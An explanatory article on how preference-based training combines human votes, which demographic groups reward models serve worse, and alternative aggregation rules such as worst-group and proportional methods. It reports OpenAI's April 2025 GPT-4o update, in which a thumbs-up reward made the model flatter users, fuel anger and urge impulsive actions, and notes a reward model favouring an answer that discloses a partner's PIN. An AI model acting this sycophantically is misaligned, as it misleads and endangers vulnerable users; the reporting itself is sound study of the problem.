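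DPO is simpler because it doesn't need a separate reward model or new answers generated during training. Rafailov and colleagues tested it on models with up to 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and found that DPO matched or beat the standard method at controlling the sentiment of text, summarising and replying in single-turn conversations.

DPO combines the votes in the same way. Shirali and colleagues show that, with enough data, it also ranks answers by Borda count when they are ordered by how much more likely training makes each one. DPO sharpens majorities to the same degree. If two answers are equally likely before training and β is 0.1, minimizing the DPO loss on a 60-40 vote again gives a split of about 98-2.

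The Stanford textbook chapter *Aggregation* warns that the match with Borda may not be exact in deployed systems. Developers may collect more comparisons of long or controversial answers than of others, and different groups of raters may judge different pairs. Both practices change whose preferences count and which alternatives the answers are compared with.

### How much current models still depend on votes

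Developers in 2025 and 2026 have used several kinds of feedback besides pooled votes. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check an answer by verifying a proof or running tests on a program. Shapira and colleagues note that if a reward based on such a check favours bad answers, somebody has specified the check wrongly, whereas a bias in a reward learned from votes reflects the people who voted. The results of these checks don't depend on what most voters prefer, but no such check exists for questions like how much a college adviser should say about financial aid.

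Companies also train models to follow written principles. Anthropic says in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 that it aimed the later stages of training at behaviour matching the values in a document it calls Claude's constitution. Principles can protect a minority in a way that votes don't, for example by requiring an adviser to mention aid. But someone still has to choose the principles and decide what happens when they conflict. Halpern and colleagues argue that this moves the problem of combining preferences up one level, as when OpenAI used people's rankings of answers to revise its defaults.

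Anthropic still uses human votes. According to the same system card, crowd workers help improve its models through "preference selection" and safety testing.

AI graders can replace many human judgements, but developers often train the graders on human votes. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a system for tasks with no checkable answer. One model writes a rubric, a list of criteria for a particular prompt, and another uses it to judge two answers. Training rewards both models when the verdict matches the preference recorded in a dataset.

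*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) applies a similar idea to long research reports. The model that writes the rubrics is rewarded for ranking the report people preferred above the one they rejected, for using the right format, and for scoring well with an AI judge. Only the first reward comes directly from human comparisons. In both systems, an AI grader could apply the majority's taste to millions of answers that no person has read. But a rubric lists its criteria, so a developer could notice that "mentions financial aid" is missing, an omission that is hard to detect from a single score.

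Some developers combine these methods. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) describes a reward that adds scores from a rubric, an overall judgement and automatic checks written as code. The formula for combining the scores is fixed and has no special way of handling severe disagreement between them. The researchers compared the results with human preferences using only three ordinary users, alongside several AI judges. In this approach, the weights given to different graders partly determine the reward, as the number of votes does in the standard method.

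Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic says in these documents how much of its training depends on votes. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists people's interactions with products such as ChatGPT, data created by experienced professionals and text generated by other AI models, but gives no figure for preference comparisons. In the model's system card, OpenAI attributes improvements in alignment to changes throughout training, from the initial data to the grading used in reinforcement learning.

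Pooled votes probably have the least influence on mathematics and code, and the most on matters such as tone, length, humour and how much unrequested advice to give. Users' preferences are also most likely to differ on those matters.

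## Which users reward models serve worse

The college chatbot that omits financial aid is an invented example. Researchers look for such gaps in real reward models by asking people whose backgrounds they know to choose between answers. They then count how often a reward model scores each person's preferred answer higher, and compare the results between groups.

### Measuring a gap

In *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2025) formed every possible pair from each set of answers a person had rated, so four answers give six pairs. A group's agreement rate is the share of its members' pairs in which the reward model favours the same answer as the person. The gap for an attribute such as religion is the difference between the highest and lowest agreement rates among its groups.

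Chance alone produces a gap between the highest and lowest group agreement rates, and the expected gap grows with the number of groups. Suppose a reward model agrees with everyone 65% of the time and each group supplies 500 independent pairs. The expected gap is about 2.4 points with two groups and about 6.6 points with ten.

A group can also have a low agreement rate because its members disagree with each other. If one group splits 80-20 on every pair of responses and another splits 65-35, a single set of scores for each group can match at most 80% of the first group's choices and 65% of the second's. The 15-point gap would remain even if each group had its own reward model.

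Those splits may come from real differences in taste or from people misreading the answers. Telling them apart takes many judgements of the same item, or repeated judgements by the same person. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) points out that when only three people label a post, a 2-1 split could mean one of them misread it. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) questions whether the people choosing always have a stable preference to report.

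*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) treats a minority choice that the shared reward model strongly rejects as more likely to be an error than a cultural difference. This would remove some careless votes, but it could also discount the choices of a student who needs financial aid and has a good reason to disagree strongly with the majority.

Unequal amounts of data may also cause the gap. *PAFO* (2026) notes that the majority group usually dominates the training data, so the shared model tends to learn that group's preferences. Retraining the model on equal numbers of choices from each group would test this. If the gap remained, it would probably be because the groups want different things.

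Checking only the overall result can miss all of this. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) gives an example in which 80% of one group and 20% of an equally large group prefer option A. A model that swaps the two groups' preferences still correctly predicts that half of all people prefer A, but it is wrong by 60 percentage points for each group.

### Three collections of choices

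PRISM, from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), was the first large dataset to link ratings of AI answers to detailed profiles of the raters. Participants talked to language models, often about their values or a controversial subject, and rated the answers on a sliding scale. Community Alignment, from *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), is larger and mostly not in English. In HUMAINE, from *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026), participants compared whole conversations with two assistants at a time.

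| | PRISM | Community Alignment | HUMAINE |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1,500 | 3,603 | 23,404 |
| Countries | 75 (by birth) | US, France, Italy, Brazil, India | US, UK |
| Judgements | 68,371 rated answers | 233,319 comparisons | 119,890 judgements on five criteria |

PRISM's participants all spoke English, and the sample leans towards white, Western and educated people. Usually only one person judged the responses to each prompt, so it is hard to tell whether judgments differ because of the people or because of their questions. In Community Alignment, at least ten people judged the responses to each of 2,582 prompts.

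Kirk and colleagues used PRISM's American sample to simulate letting a few people choose a model for everyone. When 100 white people chose, the population as a whole was, if anything, slightly happier with the result than when a representative sample of 100 chose, but non-white people were worse off. Even the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being a person's first choice when shown beside three others.

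Zhang and colleagues found that the answers people usually get to compare reflect a narrower range of values than people prefer. In a separate survey, 15,000 people in the same five countries chose between answers written to reflect different values, such as traditional or secular ones. Their choices varied widely within every country, but the English answers of 21 language models fell almost entirely on the secular and individualist side, in a region that covered only 41% of people's preferences. When a model wrote four answers to a prompt in the usual way, on average only 15% of the sets included one that reflected traditional values.

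A religious person who has to choose between four secular answers may well choose the same one as a secular person, and a reward model will then seem to serve both equally well even if it doesn't. Asking a model for four answers with diverse values raised the 15% figure to 60%, and Zhang and colleagues used this method to write most of the answers in Community Alignment.

In HUMAINE, age made the most difference to how models ranked. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places out of 28, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One Mistral model came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. Some of this variation is noise, because many of the lower-ranked models were too close to separate statistically.

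### Gaps in nine reward models

Li and colleagues tested nine reward models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, on PRISM. The table shows the range of gaps across the models and how many of the nine had a statistically significant gap.

| Attribute | Gap in agreement, percentage points | Models with a significant gap |
|---|---|---|
| Religion | 7.8 to 16.1 | 8 |
| English proficiency | 4.2 to 11.1 | 4 |
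| Ethnicity | 3.5 to 8.4 | 9 |
| Location | 2.7 to 8.1 | 8 |
| Marital status | 2.0 to 7.3 | 7 |
| Education | 2.5 to 6.0 | 2 |
| Gender | 0.8 to 5.6 | 4 |
| Age | 1.0 to 5.4 | 8 |
| Employment | 1.3 to 5.3 | 8 |

The evidence is most consistent for ethnicity and location. The gaps are largest for religion, but chance also inflates them most, because there are about ten religious groups and some are small. For one model, a 10.1-point gap between religions was not significant (p = 0.22), while a 1.0-point gap between genders was (p = 0.047). The significance test also treats every pair as independent, although each person supplied many pairs, so the last column probably overstates how many gaps are real.

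Li and colleagues suggest that larger models tend to be fairer, but warn that the models' training data also differed. The largest model had the smallest gap for age but the largest gap for religion.

In a second experiment, language models such as GPT-4o answered controversial questions as a member of each group would, and a reward model scored the answers. Answers written as a non-religious person scored higher on average than those written as a member of any religion, and answers written as a non-binary person scored lower than those written as a man or a woman. These results depend on how well the language models imitated each group. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) found that such imitations exaggerate group differences, so the reward model may have been scoring stereotypes. In that study, political views explained about 10% of the variation in real Americans' attitudes to gender roles,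 but 60 to 69% of the variation in the models' imitations.

The researchers also tried a fix, which they call FaRM. They took pairs of answers, each imitating a different group, that a reward model had scored very differently, and trained the model to score them equally. A penalty kept the model close to its original settings.

| | 2-billion-parameter model | 3-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
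| Average gap before | 5.9 points | 5.5 points |
| Average gap after | 3.4 points | 3.1 points |
| Average benchmark score before | 65.4 | 90.9 |
| Average benchmark score after | 60.8 | 82.3 |

FaRM reduced the gap by a little over 40%, but the models became worse at recognising good answers in general. Agreement rose for groups that had been badly served and fell slightly for some that had been well served. A reward model that gave every answer the same score would have no gap, so a smaller gap is not in itself an improvement. Li and colleagues tried several penalty strengths and reported the one that did best on the test data, which tends to make a method look better than it is.

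### Opinions and open answers

An older approach compares a model's opinions with those of survey respondents. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) tested early language models, now obsolete, on questions from American opinion polls. Some of the models trained on human feedback gave left-leaning answers, and the models poorly matched the opinions of people over 65 and widowed people.

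*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) applied the same method to seven open reward models, most from around 2023. The models best matched people from the American South with less formal education, contrary to the stereotype of AI as left-leaning and educated. The match depended more on the choice of reward model than on the group. On PRISM, the match with all respondents together ranged from 0.73 to 0.93 across models, where 1 is perfect. But the models tended to rank the groups in a similar order.

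*People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) compared the stated values of ten newer assistants, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, with the answers of 50,116 people in the European Social Survey. The assistants' stated values were closer to those of richer and more educated people, and of people in more Western parts of Europe. A person's country explained about as much of the variation in how closely the assistants' values matched theirs as 15 other characteristics combined.

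These two results are compatible, because Elle tested reward models on American opinions and Wightman and colleagues tested finished assistants on European ones. But AI models may not all favour the same people. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) found that language models used to label texts were at most about 5% more likely to agree with one demographic group than another, and that the favoured group changed between datasets.

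Surveys and pairwise choices limit people to answers someone else wrote. PRISM participants also described in their own words how an AI model should behave. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) sorts the 1,500 replies by the values they mentioned. Truthfulness was the most common, at 49%, and no other value reached 25%. People who wanted truthfulness meant different things by it, such as citing experts, presenting all sides or stating unpopular views.

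Some wishes conflicted. Of the people who mentioned whether AI should seem human, 57% wanted it to and 33% did not. Of those who mentioned guardrails (limits on what the AI will say or do), 65% wanted them and 23% objected. Men were 12.5 percentage points less likely than others to ask for friendliness or care, and people with graduate degrees were about 11 points more likely to ask for truthfulness. The analysis by group was exploratory, and people may not mention things they take for granted. Two people who sorted the same sample of replies agreed only moderately on how to sort them.

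Many participants made their wishes conditional, for example by asking that the AI never sound human "unless otherwise asked". Such a wish is in effect a default with an exception, which a participant can't express by choosing between two answers.

### Differences within groups

Demographic characteristics explain little of the disagreement between individuals. In *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analysed three datasets in which many people judged whether the same texts were offensive. No single characteristic, such as age or country, explained more than 6.2% of the variation between people judging the same text. Overall agreement was between 63 and 71%, and two people from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two people from different groups.

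*Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) also cites an analysis of eight datasets in which characteristics such as age, gender, income and politics explained only a limited part of the variation in judgments. The exact shares may not apply to reward models, because judging whether a text is offensive differs from choosing the better of two answers.

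Two groups can differ widely even when only a small share of the variation in votes lies between them. If the groups are equally large and their combined vote on an answer splits 50-50, that share is the square of the difference in their voting rates. A share of 6.2% corresponds to a difference of about 25 points, with one group voting 62-38 for the answer and the other 62-38 against. The two majorities want opposite defaults, yet guessing a person's vote from their group would be right only 62% of the time.

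Groups are therefore useful for checking a reward model but poor for predicting what one person wants. Wang and colleagues found that telling language models about a person's background did little to improve predictions of that person's judgements but reduced the error in predictions of group averages.

The people a default serves worst may not form a demographic group, as with the cold-prone workers in the Tokyo office. If people who object to a chatty assistant come from every age group, comparing age groups would miss most of their dissatisfaction.

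### Lower agreement and harm

Agreement rates, like the votes behind them, don't measure how much each choice mattered to the person. A ten-point gap that comes from differences in taste could do less harm than a two-point gap that comes from missing medical or financial advice.

Research on dialect comes closer to measuring harm. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on prompts and answers in mainstream American English, and on the same texts translated into African American Language, a variety of English spoken by many Black people in the US and Canada. On average, the models picked the better answer 4 percentage points less often in the translations, and the drop was significant for 12 of them. One prompt asked for a partner's iPhone PIN. In mainstream English, the reward model gave the higher score to a refusal, but in the translation it gave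 the higher score to an answer that included a PIN.

Some of that drop may come from the translation. A program converted the texts using fixed rules, and speakers of the dialect had rated the naturalness of one set of those rules at 3 out of 5. All 17 reward models scored the original answers higher than the translated ones. But when Mire and colleagues used real posts and speech with human translations into mainstream English, 11 of the 17 scored the African American Language version higher, although some of the differences were tiny. The researchers had no human-written conversations on which to repeat the accuracy test.

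Mire and colleagues tested reward models, not the assistants trained on them, so the 4 points don't show how much worse an assistant's advice would be. There is even less evidence about disabled people. Li and colleagues did not include disability among the nine attributes they compared, and HUMAINE did not recruit disabled people as a group.

A reward model can also serve users badly when it agrees closely with their choices. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked 50 PRISM conversations and found 12 with factual claims, nine of which contained at least one error. In two cases, the person had chosen the answer with the most mistakes. A reward model that agreed with those choices would reward errors, even though participants most often requested truthfulness.

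### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The flattering ChatGPT update shows how a default can harm people even when users approve of it. In a follow-up account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update to GPT-4o combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of user feedback and more recent data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

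Before release, OpenAI's model did well in automated tests, and the few users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI's launch checks included no specific test for sycophancy, so the company had to weigh the testers' impressions against good scores and users' approval. It launched the model and later called that the wrong decision.

The update reached users on 24 and 25 April. Besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI said this raised concerns about mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour, and acknowledged that many people had begun using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. On 27 April OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the problem, and the next day it began restoring the previous version.

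OpenAI's account describes these risks but does not estimate how many people were harmed. Those most at risk, people in a crisis or about to make a bad decision, might have pressed thumbs-up themselves. Comparing agreement rates between demographic groups would probably not have revealed the problem, because the votes were a poor measure of what was good for those users. The expert testers' doubts were a better warning than users' combined ratings.

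### Who the labellers are

Outsiders know little about the people whose choices train the leading models. Mire and colleagues found limited information about who labels most reward datasets, except for some open datasets and in companies' technical reports. Anthropic and OpenAI mention crowd workers and experienced professionals, but these terms don't indicate the workers' age, country or religion.

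More is known about HH, an older public dataset that Anthropic released in 2022. Zhang and colleagues report that it contains 169,352 comparisons by 115 people, an average of about 1,470 each. The records don't show who made each choice, so nobody can use them to check whether a few prolific workers with similar tastes shaped the result.

Li and colleagues suggest that the gaps by location may arise because much labelling takes place in countries where wages are low and many people speak English well. This is reasonable, but they had no records of the labellers to test it. Pay could also affect who takes part. PRISM paid £9 an hour, while Community Alignment paid between $28 and $90, depending on country and education.

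The choice of labellers affects individual judgements more than overall rankings. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compared judgements by crowd workers and experts. Switching between them typically changed a model's win rate by only about two percentage points and left a ranking of six models unchanged, but the two groups often disagreed about individual items. Reward models learn from individual items, so the choice of labellers affects them more than it affects a short ranking. AI graders don't necessarily avoid the problem, since all three that Jha tested agreed more with the crowd workers than with the experts.

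## Other ways to combine preferences in one shared model

A developer can keep a single model for everyone and still change the rule for combining people's preferences. In the financial-aid example, each of three common rules gives a different answer.

| Rule | Omit (X) | Mention briefly (Z) | Explain fully (Y) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority choice (share who like the answer best) | 80% | 0% | 20% | X |
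| Average value | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.76 | Z |
| Worst-group objective (value to the group that gets least) | 0 | 0.6 | 0.7 | Y |

The worst-group objective picks the answer with the highest value for the group that values it least. The majority would rather read about something else and values a full explanation less than any other group does, but still values it at 0.7.

Group size affects the average but not the worst-group objective. The average would favour omitting aid if fewer than about 8% of users needed it, and the full explanation if more than about 38% did. The worst-group objective favours the full explanation even if only one user in a million needs aid.

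There are also rules in between. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, use a formula with an adjustable setting, α:

combined score = (1/α) · log(average of e^(α · r))

Here r is one person's score for an answer. When α is close to zero, the formula gives the ordinary average, and as α becomes very negative, it approaches the lowest score. In the financial-aid example, the brief mention wins until α falls to about -13.6, and below that the full explanation wins. Park and colleagues justify the formula with six axioms, such as treating everyone alike, but these don't determine α, so someone still has to decide how much extra weight to give people who are badly served.

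### Training for the group served worst

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) turned the worst-group objective into a training method. It first groups people by their votes. An algorithm assigns each person to whichever of several reward models best predicts their choices, refits each model to the people assigned to it, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. This requires a record of which votes came from the same person, but not personal details such as age or income.

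This produces one reward model per group. Developers then train a single language model to maximise

lowest group's average score - β · (distance from the starting model)

At each step, training raises the score of whichever group is currently lowest. If another group falls behind, training switches to that one.

The trained model can also vary its answers. If the college chatbot mentioned aid briefly 46% of the time and explained it fully 54% of the time, both groups would get an average value of about 0.82. Always explaining it fully would give the worst-served group only 0.7. *MPO* (2025) shows that the worst-group objective is equivalent to a weighted average with the weights chosen to make the result as low as possible. In this example, that means counting the minority as 38% of users instead of 20%.

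In a small first experiment, Chakraborty and colleagues trained GPT-2, an early language model, to write film reviews for two artificial groups, a majority who wanted positive reviews and a minority who wanted short ones. With a single reward model, the reviews became very positive but no shorter. The researchers report that MaxMin-RLHF served both groups better and also worked on a model with 7 billion parameters.

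They also proved what they call an impossibility result, which shows that a model trained on a single reward falls short of one tuned to a particular group, and that the minimum shortfall is larger for groups that are small or have distinctive preferences. But if groups want different things, any shared model, including one trained with MaxMin-RLHF, will fall short of a tailored one. The theorem is therefore a better argument against sharing a model than for the worst-group objective.

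### Small groups

The quality of a group's reward model depends on the group's votes, and a minority supplies few of them. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2026) repeated the film-review experiment with minorities of different sizes in *SharedRep-RLHF*. MaxMin-RLHF brought the minority close to parity only when that group made up about 20% of the population.

Their alternative, SharedRep-RLHF, assumes that groups care about the same few features of an answer but weight them differently. It learns the features from everyone's votes and uses each group's own votes only to learn that group's weights. The table shows the minority's average score in two further experiments, one with film reviews and one with school mathematics problems. In the mathematics experiment, the minority wanted the model to ask guiding questions.

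| Minority's share | Reviews, MaxMin | Reviews, SharedRep | Mathematics, MaxMin | Mathematics, SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

A model trained on the groups' true scores reached 0.81 for reviews and 0.41 for mathematics, well above both methods. SharedRep-RLHF did better for small minorities, but MaxMin-RLHF did better in mathematics once the minority reached 15%. The results are also erratic (MaxMin-RLHF scored lower with a 5% minority than with a 1% one), so some of the differences may be due to chance in training. Computer programs simulated both groups' preferences, which were much simpler than real people's.

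Under the worst-group objective, errors in a small group's scores affect everybody. If a reward model fitted to a few dozen careless votes gives every answer a low score, training will focus on raising that group's scores and serve everyone else less well. Identifying the worst-served group can also take a lot of data. In Mukherjee and colleagues' analysis, the number of votes that guarantees a correct identification grows sixteenfold when a measure of the difference between groups halves.

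*APPA* (2026), a later method, adjusts the weights of different groups during training and reports both the average and the lowest group score. It averages each group's results over all the test questions before finding the lowest score. A model could therefore fail one group badly on a few questions, such as those about money, and still look fair.

### Drawing groups and comparing their scores

The worst-group objective protects only groups that a person or algorithm has identified. Suppose the college chatbot's developer divided students by region, and 20% of students in each region needed aid. Each region would have the same average values as the whole population, so the objective would favor the brief mention, just as the average does, and the students who need aid would get no extra protection. Dividing people by age or sex could fail in the same way, since these characteristics explain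 little of the disagreement between individuals. Clustering people by their votes avoids this problem, but the developer still has to choose the number of clusters.

Comparing scores between groups is harder because votes don't show whether a constant has been added to all of a group's scores, and the worst-group objective depends on that constant. If the minority's values in the financial-aid example all rose by 1, to 1.0 for X, 1.6 for Z and 2.0 for Y, the Bradley-Terry model would predict the same votes. But the lowest group values would be 1.0 for X, 0.95 for Z and 0.7 for Y, so the objective would favor X, which omits aid.

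Mukherjee and colleagues acknowledge this and restrict the form of the reward model to make the scores comparable. These restrictions produce a definite answer, but they don't show that a score of 0.6 means the same thing to both groups. Ratings on a shared scale would be better evidence, although people also use rating scales differently.

The objective also gives groups a reason to understate how well the model serves them, because doing so will direct more of the training toward them. Park and colleagues propose a remedy from auction theory, which charges each labeller an amount that depends on their answers and is set so that honesty is their best strategy. This might work with paid labellers, but it would be hard to charge users for pressing a thumbs-up button.

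### Predicting a range of scores

Distributional preference learning, the method Siththaranjan and colleagues used to detect hidden context, doesn't require groups. It predicts a range of scores for each answer, and a wide range is a sign of disagreement. The range is either a bell curve with a mean and a spread or a set of probabilities for evenly spaced scores. During training, the model treats each choice as a comparison of two scores drawn at random, one from each answer's range.

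A developer can then rank answers by the low end of their ranges instead of the middle. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this on the pooled helpfulness and harmlessness votes, using the score that each answer has a 1% chance of falling below.

| Reward model | Preferred the harmful answer to a jailbreak | Picked the more helpful answer to a harmless prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
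| Bell curve, ranked by mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Bell curve, ranked by low end | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Evenly spaced scores, ranked by mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Evenly spaced scores, ranked by low end | 13.4% | 66.2% |

One jailbreak asked for an encyclopaedia article on the tools needed to cut down a stop sign. The harmful answer had a higher mean score than the refusal, but its range was wide enough that its low end was lower. Predicting ranges was not enough by itself, since both new models did worse than the standard one when answers were ranked by mean score.

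If the method recovered the true ranges in the financial-aid example, the low ends would be 0 for omitting aid, 0.6 for a brief mention and 0.7 for a full explanation. Ranking by the low end would then choose the full explanation, as the worst-group objective does, without anyone having to identify the groups. But the votes may not be enough to recover those ranges. When people always pick their favourite, X beats Z, Z beats Y and X beats Y, each by 80 to 20. Any set of ranges in which people disagree most about X has a mirror image in which they disagree most about Y, and both fit the votes equally well. A cautious developer could therefore avoid the answer the minority needs. It is safer to use the method to flag questions for investigation than as an automatic rule, and Siththaranjan and colleagues also recommend examining the disputed answers by hand.

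### Answers in proportion to opinion

If 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% prefer another, standard training pushes the model towards always giving the first. A proportional rule would have the model give the first answer 51% of the time and the second 49%. The simplest version sets each answer's frequency to the share of people who rank it first.

Pairwise votes aren't enough to determine how many people rank each answer first. Suppose half of people rank three answers A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every pair ties 50-50, and nobody ranks B first. If the rankings were B, A, C and C, A, B instead, every pair would still tie, but half of people would rank B first.

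In *Population-Proportional Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) work out what shares of people could like each answer best, given the votes, and choose a mixture of answers close to those shares. They prove two guarantees that standard reward learning cannot offer, and neither can Nash learning, which looks for a mixture of answers that no other mixture would beat in a vote. The first is that an answer's probability is always at least some fraction of the share of people who like it best. The second is a limit, tied to a group's size, on how likely the group can make its favourite answer by misreporting its preferences. An adjustable setting moves the result towards the answer that beats every other in a head-to-head vote, if there is one. They tested the method on recommendation tasks and language models.

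Proportional answers work badly in the financial-aid example. People who like an answer best vote for it against every rival, so its lowest vote share against any rival is an upper limit on the share of people who like it best. The limits are 80% for omitting aid and 20% for each of the other answers. Scaling them to add up to 100% gives a chatbot that omits aid 67% of the time, mentions it briefly 17% of the time and explains it fully 17% of the time. A student who needs aid would then get an average value of 0.27, compared with 0.6 if the chatbot always mentioned it briefly. The mixture reflects the population's opinions, but each student gets one of the answers at random.

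Proportional answers make more sense for stories, jokes or matters of taste, where variety is useful and an unlucky draw does little harm. For controversial questions, *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) suggests choosing a small set of answers that represents the voters well and listing them all in one reply. Everybody then sees their own view, though the reply is longer.

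### What Arrow's theorem implies

People sometimes cite Arrow's impossibility theorem as proof that no AI model can represent everyone's preferences fairly. The economist Kenneth Arrow considered rules that combine individual rankings of three or more options into one collective ranking. He wanted a rule to accept any set of individual rankings, always produce a consistent order, rank A above B if everyone prefers A to B, and order A and B based only on how people rank those two. He proved that only dictatorships, in which one person's preferences always prevail, meet all four conditions.

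Conitzer and colleagues say the usual lesson is to give up the last condition and let other options affect how A and B are ranked. The Borda count does this, which is why a clumsy third answer can change the winner. Using 1,519 questions from Pew surveys, Shirali and colleagues estimated that changing how often each option appeared in the comparisons could alter the Borda ranking for 306 questions (20%) and the top option for 136.

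The theorem does not imply that the remaining rules are equally good or that they agree. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters: 4 rank the options A > B > C, 4 rank them A > C > B, 9 rank them B > C > A, 4 rank them C > A > B and 2 rank them C > B > A.

| Rule | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Borda count | Two points for each first place, one for each second | C, B, A |
| Instant runoff | Remove the option with the fewest first places and recount | A, B, C |
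| Ranked pairs | Follow the head-to-head majorities, ignoring the narrowest if they form a cycle | B, C, A |

Each option wins under one of the rules. Arrow's theorem also applies only to rankings. If people could report how much they valued each answer on a common scale, ranking answers by average value would satisfy versions of all four conditions.

Reward models can also break basic voting conditions. A reward model that adds up weighted features sometimes overrides a unanimous preference. It can also go against the majority on some pairs even when a ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair is available. Ge and colleagues proved that this happens with a broad class of training losses, so replacing the Bradley-Terry loss with a similar one wouldn't help. A rule that uses only the majority's choice on each pair can fix the problem with majorities, but no such rule can always respect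 unanimous preferences.

Their own rule does both. It fills the ranking from the top. For each position, it chooses the answer that beats the most others head-to-head, out of those the reward model can place there. It never ranks an answer above one that everybody prefers. The work is theoretical, and Ge and colleagues say they weren't trying to outperform existing methods. Their rule wouldn't help the minority in the financial-aid example either, because it must put an answer first if most people do, so it would omit aid.

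### The case for a weighted average

Shirali and colleagues argue that a weighted average of users' scores is the only well-defined target for a shared model, because its ranking of answers doesn't depend on the unknown constants that affect the worst-group objective. For example, adding 1 to all the minority's scores raises every answer's average by 0.2, so the ranking doesn't change. They prove that, under weak technical conditions, only weighted averages have this property. They favour equal weights because counting some people more than others would need a strong justification.

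The proof rules out the worst-group objective only when people's scores are inferred from votes alone. With ratings on a common scale, the constants would no longer be arbitrary. Averaging also compares the strength of different people's preferences. In the Bradley-Terry model, someone who chooses consistently appears to have stronger preferences than someone who wavers, so decisive people get more influence, even if they care no more about the answer.

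*Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) argues that averaging in the training objective serves minorities badly, and leaves tests on production data to later work. But standard training averages people's votes rather than how much they value each response, and averaging those values would have helped the minority in the financial-aid example.

Reaching that average requires some information about who gave each vote. Shirali and colleagues show that knowing which pairs of votes came from the same person is enough for an approximate correction to direct preference optimisation (DPO). These pairs indicate how much people's preferences vary, which standard DPO does not take into account.

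An exact method for learning the average preference needs a vote from every type of user on every pair of answers, and uses only the pairs on which all types agree. If each type chooses according to the Bradley-Terry model, the odds of all types choosing A rather than all choosing B are the product of their individual odds. The logarithm of those odds is therefore the sum of each type's difference in score between A and B, or the average difference multiplied by the number of types. In a test with three simulated types of user, who preferred long, short and medium-length text, this method raised a reward model's agreement with the true average from 89.6% to 93.9%.

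The drawback is that the method discards every disagreement. In the test, the researchers resampled the simulated votes until all three types agreed, which a developer can't do with real people. They also proved that, with more than three types, any exact method that trains the language model directly on votes must discard disagreements. Training a separate reward model for each type and averaging the scores avoids this but costs more.

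*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) describes how much value a shared model can lose when each person supplies only one comparison. It measures this loss as distortion, the average value of the best possible mixture of answers divided by that of the mixture learned from votes. If people choose an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 only 73% of the time, the best distortion any method can guarantee is about 1.08. If they do so 99.3% of the time, the best guarantee is about 2.5, because consistent choices reveal less about how strong a preference is. Nash learning achieves these guarantees, but only for the population as a whole.

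In an experiment with people's ratings of four coffees, Nash learning had an average distortion of 1.28 for the worst-served group, meaning that the group's own best mixture would have been worth 28% more to it, on average, than the one Nash learning chose. Brodkey and colleagues reduced the distortion to 1.08, but their method gives different groups different answers, so it no longer provides a single default.

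Shirali and colleagues call the choice of aggregation rule "inherently a social and policy question" and accept that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more weight.

### Values that are not put to a vote

Some researchers think preferences shouldn't decide certain matters, however those preferences are combined. Kazeev and Phan (2026) argue in *Position* that AI should meet fixed minimum standards of competence, factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. A model should solve the user's problem as well as it can while staying accurate, honest and lawful, and refuse if it can't do both. Beyond these standards, they want models to adapt to local conventions and to present a range of views on real trade-offs, such as the one between economic growth and conservation.

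Kazeev and Phan's best argument is that people reward answers they wouldn't endorse on reflection. Users say they want accuracy but often approve of agreement, as they did with the flattering ChatGPT update, and a different aggregation rule wouldn't have fixed that. They also point to harmful views with wide support, reporting that around 30% of adults worldwide believe that raising a child properly requires physical punishment.

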